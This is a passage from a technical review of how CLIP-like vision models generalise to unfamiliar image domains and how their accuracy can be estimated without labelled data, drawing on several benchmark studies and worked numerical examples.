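Objects classed as "never together" could still have appeared in the same picture, because an object counted only if it was in both the picture and the caption. A picture of a bicycle with a dog in the background, captioned "my new bicycle", did not count as a dog and a bicycle together. The method also could not detect styles reliably, so Wiedemer and colleagues did not test sketches of familiar objects.

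### How often a concept appears

Even when a concept is present in the pretraining data, a few examples may not be enough. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five pretraining collections, then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. A concept was usually an object, such as a species of bird, but could also be an activity or a scene. For CLIP, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency $f$:

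$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f.$$

If a model scores 40% on a concept with 1,000 training pictures, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points, it needs 100,000 pictures to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%. The image generators showed the same kind of relationship in ratings of how good their pictures looked and how well the pictures matched the prompts.

The relationship held when the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests, although accuracy fell substantially. It also held for models trained entirely on generated pictures. But it is still a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. For example, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird are among the 290 rarest concepts, which the researchers collected into a new test called *Let It Wag!*. Both closely resemble related species, so a classifier might struggle with them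 even if they were common in the training data.

CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on this test of rare concepts than on ImageNet. Among larger models, however, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved.

Switching to another web collection is unlikely to help much with rare concepts, because concepts that are rare in one collection are mostly rare in the others. More than two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies, and frequencies were strongly correlated across collections (between 0.63 and 0.97), even though the collections differed greatly in size and selection.

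Udandarao and colleagues counted what the pictures showed, not their styles, so they did not measure whether sketches or X-rays follow a similar curve. It would be reasonable to expect that they do, and the mixing experiments with renditions also point that way.

### The match between a picture and its label

In conventional domain generalisation, developers fine-tune CLIP on real source domains before testing it on a new one. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found that this fine-tuning mostly doesn't teach CLIP what it failed to learn from the web.

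Teterwak and colleagues compared two ways of predicting, before fine-tuning, which test pictures the model would later get right. They measured each test picture's similarity to the nearest picture in LAION-400M, and its alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the text vector of its correct label, such as "a photo of a horse". Similarity to the nearest picture predicted accuracy only modestly well. The alignment score was a much better predictor, with accuracy near zero for the lowest scores and close to perfect for the highest. Their alignment hypothesis is that, after fine-tuning, a model will do well on the pictures that pretraining had already matched to their labels.

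They then split the five standard benchmarks at an alignment score of 0.21. They left out pictures scoring below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and those scoring above 0.4, because they often contained the label as written text. CLIPood, one of the best methods tested, fine-tunes CLIP while keeping it close to its original state. The last row is for a model that also trained on pictures from the target domain.

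| Method | Well matched, average | Poorly matched, average | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 | 81.4 | 80.2 | 48.1 | 4.5 | 26.3 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 42.9 | 16.5 | 22.3 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 87.2 | 80.7 | 63.9 | 19.9 | 33.9 |
| Trained on the target domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 61.9 | 83.2 | 48.8 |

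(The last five columns are for poorly matched pictures only.)

CLIPood scored almost 28 points lower on the poorly matched pictures than on the well-matched ones. A combination of two older methods did just as well on the poorly matched pictures, at 57.2%, so recent methods have improved mainly on pictures that CLIP already matched well.

The failure is less general than the averages suggest. The model trained on the target domain also lost 15 points on the poorly matched pictures, so some of them were simply harder. About two thirds of CLIPood's remaining shortfall comes from Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife-camera pictures on which text-based methods also fail. On poorly matched PACS pictures, CLIPood still got 87.2%, and on OfficeHome it did slightly better than the model trained on the target domain.

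A low alignment score is also hard to interpret. Teterwak and colleagues call the poorly matched pictures "out-of-pretraining", but they make no assumption about how the match arose. A picture can score low because its domain is missing from the web, the object is small, or the background shows something else. Larger objects did score higher on most of the benchmarks. Zero-shot CLIP also chooses a label by the same similarity, so a low score partly identifies pictures that CLIP already gets wrong. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't repair these errors, but it is less direct evidence of domain contamination than training CLIP without renditions.

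### Distortions that are rare on the web

The best counter-evidence comes from *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a test designed to be new even to models trained on web data. Older tests added blur, noise or compression errors to ImageNet photographs, but the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures. *LAION-C* therefore introduces six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. The researchers tested 58 vision models, and 19 people in a laboratory, on 16 broad classes such as dogs, boats and chairs.

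The best model matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. It was far ahead on stickers, overlapping shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, but people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. People had easily beaten models on similar tests a few years earlier, so familiarity with these kinds of picture can't explain all of the models' improvement.

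Familiarity with the distortions still made a large difference. One large model, pretrained with CLIP on LAION, scored 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on stickers. Fine-tuning it on other pictures with the same distortions raised those scores to 80.6% and 67.4%. Photo mosaics and glitch effects exist online, so these distortions are probably rare in the training data rather than absent.

This may be compatible with the photographs-only result, although the two seem to conflict. The models in the distortion test had trained on far more varied pictures than photographs alone, and experiments by Kempf and colleagues suggest that variety helps with unseen styles. Telling a distorted dog from a boat is also easier than choosing among hundreds of classes.

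Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet instead of retraining it. They fine-tuned it so that its vectors for DomainNet pictures became hard to tell from those for random noise, while still training it on ordinary captioned pictures. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on quick drawings from 12.1% to 0.3%. They then fine-tuned the model on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. All the existing methods did worse as the datasets became less like ImageNet, and the decline was steeper than for the original CLIP.

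This is weaker evidence than retraining. The forgetting was only partial for sketches, and it also damaged abilities that the researchers wanted to keep. Accuracy on ImageNet was 48.8%, compared with 52.0% for a model that had the same extra training without the forgetting. This general damage may have caused some of the later failures.

### Does it matter if the model works?

Someone who needs to sort pencil sketches of dogs and horses doesn't need the sketches to be new to CLIP, and earlier exposure to similar ones helps. Cho and colleagues rely on this when they treat CLIP as a stand-in for source domains that nobody collected. The experiments with renditions support this approach, because including millions of renditions in the training data barely lowered accuracy on photographs and nearly doubled it on renditions. For a common style, broad pretraining is probably the most practical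 solution.

A benchmark score can mislead when people use it to predict performance in another domain. CLIP's score of 96% on PACS is a fair estimate of how it will do on other common styles of drawing, but a poor estimate for images from a new kind of scanner, because the web contains many drawings and perhaps no such scans.

The people with the best reasons to avoid collecting data often work with private images, such as pictures of turbine defects or hospital scans, that web collections are unlikely to contain in large numbers. CLIP may still work on these images if they resemble public ones closely enough, but its success on sketches is little evidence that it will.

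### Consequences for text vectors and generated pictures

None of these experiments used PromptStyler or its successors, but most of the findings should apply to those methods too. They leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so they can't recognise a sketched horse unless the encoder already gives it a suitable vector. An encoder trained only on photographs would probably give many sketches unsuitable vectors, and a classifier trained on text has no pictures to learn a correction from. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) released their photographs-only models, so anyone could run PromptStyler on one of them and measure how much accuracy it keeps on sketches. That would be a much better test of whether invented style words help with new domains than another comparison on PACS.

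The alignment result probably applies too, though less certainly. All the fine-tuning methods in that comparison trained on real source pictures and still failed on many pictures that were poorly matched to their text. A method that works only from text would probably do no better, especially since its classifier also depends on how well pictures match text.

When a classifier is trained on generated pictures, the test domains are really new only if the generator has not seen them either. Li and colleagues (2024) used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, where the strict classifiers labelled only 0.4% of images as renditions. Paintings and sketches were therefore fairly new to the classifier, but not to Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on web pictures in many styles. None of these studies trained an image generator on photographs alone and then tested whether it could produce a sketch,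 so they do not directly measure how well a generator can produce styles missing from its training data.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect little generalisation beyond the training data. The researchers trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. A model trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels reliably drew them up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Models asked for numbers of objects just outside the training range succeeded about half the time. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no clear difference to either result.

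Rotation was a partial exception, since four of ten models drew an arrow correctly at every angle outside the training range. However, the designers had supplied part of the answer by giving these models each angle as a sine and a cosine, which builds in the fact that a full turn returns to the start.

The models did better at combining properties such as colour and shape, and seeing more of the possible combinations helped them more than seeing many pictures of a few. This favours asking a language model for many different settings over drawing many pictures of each one. But the settings must still consist of things the generator has learned to draw, and results from small models trained on coloured shapes are only a rough guide to how well a large generator can draw a setting such as a fairytale forest.

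Son and colleagues came closest to testing invented domains on a model with less prior exposure. A language model proposed 512 styles, such as pixel art, and Stable Diffusion 3 drew eight pictures in each. The CLIP model that had partly forgotten DomainNet averaged 45.5% on the 33 datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and captioned pictures raised this to 49.0%, and fine-tuning that also used the generated pictures raised it to 52.1%. The extra gain depended on a loss that separated style information from class information, and without it the generated pictures and their descriptions made almost no difference. The generator and the language model had not forgotten the styles that CLIP had, so the generated pictures could have reintroduced that knowledge.

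Contamination is less of a concern with methods that don't start from web-trained models. DEKAN's networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so its 80.2% on PACS sketches is better evidence of generalisation to a new style than CLIP's higher score. The robot-vision networks of Tobin and colleagues could be trained from random weights on simulated images alone, in which case every real photograph in the test was new to them.

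## How can anyone tell, without data, whether such a model will work?

Developers normally hold back some labelled data, called a validation set. They use it to choose settings, such as how long to train, and to estimate how often the finished model will be wrong. Someone who has only the words "dog" and "horse" can't do either in the usual way.

### Choosing settings is part of the method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They say that choosing settings is at least as hard a learning problem as training the model, and needs its own assumption about the target domain. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods under three such rules.

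| Choose the settings with the best accuracy on | Assumption or requirement | ERM, average of 7 datasets | Best method, average of 7 datasets | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training domains | the target resembles the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | all domains come from one meta-distribution | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
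| Labelled examples from the target domain | target labels are available | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the rules. On Colored MNIST, however, IRM tied with ERM under the first rule and beat it by almost 12 points under the third, which uses target labels. A paper that used target labels without saying so could report a large success that users without those labels could not reproduce.

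"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports that its version of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) beat the best published results at the time, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% accuracy on PACS. The paper gives a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning as likely reasons. Many earlier gains over ERM may therefore have come from comparisons with a weak baseline.

The first two rules need source data and the third needs target data, so none of them works with class names alone. Krueger and colleagues, who proposed risk extrapolation, suggested choosing settings on a separate dataset that has several domains. A data-free method can be tuned this way, but the settings will carry over only if that dataset resembles the new task.

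### How two text-based methods chose theirs

PromptStyler, which trains a classifier on invented style words, uses one configuration for every benchmark, with 80 styles and 100 training steps per style, so anyone with a new task can copy it. The exact numbers also matter little. Cho and colleagues found that 5 styles were enough to beat zero-shot CLIP, and that 20 styles or 20 steps gave decent results. They tested this on the same four benchmarks as their main results, so test scores may have influenced the configuration, but probably not by much.

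Domain Prompt Learning, the 2026 method that also adjusts a style word to each test picture, uses different settings for each benchmark, with the number of styles ranging from 2 to 50. Chen and colleagues describe these choices as empirical. They say they used 2 styles for VLCS because all four of its domains are photographs, but the method is supposed to work without such knowledge of the target domain.

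A new user would struggle to work out from these settings how many styles another dataset needs. OfficeHome has 65 classes and uses 50 styles, while DomainNet has more domains and five times as many classes but uses 10. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy drops only slightly when the number is too small or too large. But the method's average lead over PromptStyler is at most 1.2 points, so even a slight drop could matter.

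Using one fixed value everywhere has its own risks, as when task arithmetic, with its scale fixed at 1, collapsed on DomainNet.

### A few words in the prompt can matter more than the method

Even plain zero-shot classification requires choosing the wording of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues replaced the usual photo prompt with "a random style of a ...", CLIP's accuracy on VLCS with ViT-B/16 fell from 82.8% to 70.3%. That loss is about ten times PromptStyler's average gain over the photo prompt with the same encoder.

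In the table below, the first two rows come from Cho and colleagues and the last from Chen and colleagues.

| Prompt | VLCS, ResNet-50 | VLCS, ViT-B/16 | VLCS, ViT-L/14 | PACS, ResNet-50 | PACS, ViT-B/16 | PACS, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 76.0 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 90.6 | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| "a photo of a ..." | 80.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 90.7 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| "a random style of a ..." | 79.8 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 97.7 |

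The style wording was the best of the three on PACS with ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but the worst on VLCS with both larger encoders. Someone who tuned the prompt on PACS and then used it on photographs could lose 12 points without warning.

Chen and colleagues report that the style wording raised ResNet-50's average over four benchmarks from 70.2% to 72.7%. However, their baseline is identical to Cho and colleagues' scores for the bare class name. The photo prompt averages 72.3%, so the style wording improves on it by only 0.4 points.

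Adjusting the prompt to each test picture doesn't repair bad wording. With ViT-B/16, test-time prompt tuning scored 83.3% on VLCS when it started from its usual prompt and 70.4% when it started from the style wording.

### Why every estimate of accuracy needs an assumption

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy in use from the unlabelled target-domain pictures it receives. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that none can work for every kind of shift. Even with unlimited labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target data, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the assumptions made about the shift also determine the correct label probabilities in the target domain. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier.

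Suppose a classifier labels an animal a horse whenever its neck looks long, and a dog otherwise. In the source photographs, half the animals are horses and half are dogs, and 90% of the horses and 40% of the dogs look long-necked, so the classifier is right 75% of the time. In the target pictures, 80% of the animals look long-necked.

The unlabelled pictures fit two explanations equally well. If dogs and horses look the same as before but there are more horses, 80% of the animals are horses and accuracy rises to 84%. If a long neck instead indicates a horse exactly as often as before, accuracy falls to about 73%.

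### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen label. This assumes that a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time, which often stops being true after a distribution shift.

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), makes a weaker assumption. It gives each picture a score $s(x)$, such as the model's confidence, and uses labelled source data to find a threshold $t$ for which

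$$\Pr_{\text{source}}\big[s(x)<t\big]=\text{error on the source}.$$

The estimated error on the target is then $\Pr_{\text{target}}[s(x)<t]$. If the model gets 10% of source pictures wrong and 10% of all source pictures score below 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If 25% of target pictures score below 0.6, the estimated error is 25% and the estimated accuracy is 75%. This assumes that the same threshold remains right in the target domain.

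This worked well on many image datasets. On new photographs collected to imitate ImageNet, the estimates were off by 0.8 points on average. But when familiar categories contained kinds of object absent from training, the average error was 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset.

Setting the threshold requires labelled source data, which someone with only class names does not have. A hospital that plans to delete its scans could calculate the threshold first and store it with the model, since it is a single number.

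Confidence estimates can also be low when a model is right. CLIP often recognises the art and toys in *ImageNet-R* well. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ViLU, an existing uncertainty estimator for CLIP, confused such changes of style with new kinds of object and became unreliable even where CLIP remained accurate.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

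Two models can be compared on unlabelled pictures by counting how often they give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a surprising regularity in this count. Across many neural networks, accuracy on the target is often a linear function of accuracy on the source, after a standard transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability):

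$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+b.$$

When this holds, the agreement between pairs of networks follows a line with nearly the same $a$ and $b$. Unlabelled pictures are enough to fit this line, and we can use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

For pictures with artificial fog, the agreement line had $a=0.870$ and $b=-0.239$. It predicts 81% accuracy for a network that scores 90% on clear pictures. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted with labels predicts 80%.

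The method requires labelled source data and several networks, though saved copies from different stages of one training run can be enough. If agreement doesn't follow a line, accuracy probably doesn't either, which gives the method a built-in check. In most tests where agreement did follow a line, a refined version of the method was off by about 2 points or less.

The linear relationship did not hold for wildlife cameras or for cancer tissue from different hospitals, where the estimates were off by about 5 points, compared with about 12 for ATC. But these two tests are close to the situations in which people most need an estimate.

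Agreement between classifiers may be even less informative for text-based methods. Two classifiers trained on different style words but using the same CLIP image encoder share any errors in its vectors, so they may agree on a wrong answer.

### Estimating accuracy from the match with text

Teterwak and colleagues' alignment score measures the similarity between a picture and the text of its correct label. The score predicted accuracy well even after fine-tuning, but calculating it requires the correct label.

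A user could replace the alignment score with a picture's highest similarity to any class name. The two are equal when zero-shot CLIP classifies the picture correctly, but the substitute is too high when CLIP picks a wrong label. For example, if a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog" and 0.28 to "horse", its alignment score is 0.25 but the substitute is 0.28. Low similarity to every class name may still be a useful warning that the pictures or the class names are unfamiliar.

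### An estimate that is confidently wrong

Garg and colleagues point out that ATC can overestimate accuracy when the useful features are weaker in the target domain. The example below uses invented numbers in their simple model of a classifier that relies partly on a misleading cue.

An example classifier tells horses from dogs by adding two scores. The shape score is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 4 for a horse, and between 0 and −4 for a dog. The background score is 1 for grass and −1 for a room. The classifier answers "horse" if the total is positive, and its confidence depends on how far the total is from zero.

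In the source pictures, the background matches the animal 90% of the time, with horses on grass and dogs indoors. The classifier makes a mistake only when the background conflicts with the shape and the shape's number is smaller than 1. This happens in a quarter of the conflicting pictures, or 2.5% of all pictures. ATC therefore sets its threshold at a distance of 0.5 from zero, so that 2.5% of pictures fall below it.

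The target pictures are hazy, so shape contributes at most 0.5 in either direction. They come from a rescue centre where 90% of the horses are in stables and 90% of the dogs are on lawns. For a horse in a stable, the total is between −1 and −0.5, so the classifier labels it a dog. It misclassifies every horse in a stable and every dog on a lawn, but none of these pictures falls below the threshold. ATC therefore estimates an accuracy of 100%, while the true accuracy is 10%.

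Average confidence would at least show a change. With the usual conversion of totals into probabilities, it falls from about 91% to 69%, still far above 10%.

Checking whether networks agree also fails if the others learned to rely on the background in the same way. A second classifier that adds or subtracts 0.9 for the background would give the same answer as the first on every target picture. A third that ignored the background would always be right and would disagree with the other two 90% of the time, but without labels nobody could tell which to trust.

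### Tests on newer models

In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures by asking whether a given object was present. Some pictures had a pasted sentence that denied the presence of an object in plain view. Models that gave the wrong answer that the sentence suggested were still 86% confident on average, compared with 94% on clean pictures.

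The researchers used nine label-free estimates to choose among 30 models. With the misleading sentences, choosing by confidence gave a model more than 40 points worse than the best. But on ordinary COCO photographs, it gave a model within 0.6 points of the best, on average, for questions about objects that the scene suggested but did not contain.

Their own method measures in advance how strongly each model relies on a misleading cue, by editing 100 labelled source pictures. It then estimates

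$$\text{target error}\approx\text{source error}+\text{reliance}\times\text{share of misleading questions}.$$

Suppose half the target questions are misleading. A model with a source error of 5% and a reliance of 40 points has an estimated error of 25%. A model with a source error of 12% and a reliance of 10 points has an estimated error of 17%, so it is the better choice despite doing worse on the source.

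With pasted sentences, this method chose models within 3 points of the best one. On new pictures from two other collections, the models it chose had an average error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for models chosen by source error alone. It did not clearly improve results on COCO. The user has to know which cue to test. For questions about scenes, the method also needed 650 to 1,200 labelled target items to calibrate the detector that counts misleading questions.

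### What a task description allows

With only a task description, a user can look for a public dataset that resembles the task and test the model on it. *LOVM* (2023) formalises a similar idea as the problem of ranking CLIP-like models and predicting their accuracy from class names and a task description. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) describes the usual approach, which combines each model's results on other tasks according to how similar those tasks are to the new one.

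However, a description may leave out what makes the task hard. PromptStyler's accuracy on wildlife camera images differed by up to 26 points between locations, although the class names were the same. A ranking can also be good overall but wrong about the best model. Mohammad and Younis found that an older method, Mandoline, ranked models more accurately than their own method did on two collections, but put a worse model first.

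The user can also check the prompts. Ambiguous names such as "crane" need a definition, and a prompt should mention the kind of picture only if the user knows it. If not, averaging several phrasings is safer than relying on one.

Another test is to run the classifier on generated pictures. If it fails on clear generated pictures of horses, something is probably wrong with the classifier, the class names or the generator. Success is only weak evidence that the classifier will work on real pictures, because classifiers are often more accurate on generated ones.

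Unlabelled target pictures allow a stricter check of the prompt's wording. The accuracies of two prompts can't differ by more than the share of pictures on which they disagree. If they disagree on 1% of pictures, the choice between them changes accuracy by at most one percentage point. If they disagree on 30%, at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. Prompts that agree, as in the rescue-centre example, may both be wrong.

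### What a small labelled sample adds

Labels remove most of this guesswork. For a model with accuracy $a$, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ randomly chosen labelled pictures is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

If a model is 80% accurate, testing it on 100 pictures estimates its accuracy with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Far fewer pictures are enough to detect a very inaccurate model. For example, the rescue-centre classifier would have about a 1 in 600 chance of getting at least five of ten pictures right.

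To compare two prompts, the user needs to label only the pictures that the prompts classify differently, because the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. Using the same sample to choose settings and to report accuracy makes the accuracy look too high. If 20 settings all had a true accuracy of 80% and their scores varied independently, the best would typically score about 87% on 100 pictures. The user can avoid this by measuring the chosen setting's accuracy on a second sample.

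Mohammad and Younis compared their method with choosing the model that made the fewest mistakes on labelled target questions. On two collections, choosing with up to 100 labels gave results 1 to 4 points worse than their method, while choosing with 650 labels came within 0.4 points of it. On COCO, 100 labels were enough to do better than their method.

Like a training set, the sample should cover as many domains as possible. If a model's error averages 20% and varies between wildlife cameras with a standard deviation of 10 points, a hundred labelled pictures from one camera give a standard error of about 11 points. Labelling ten pictures from each of ten cameras instead reduces it to 5 points.
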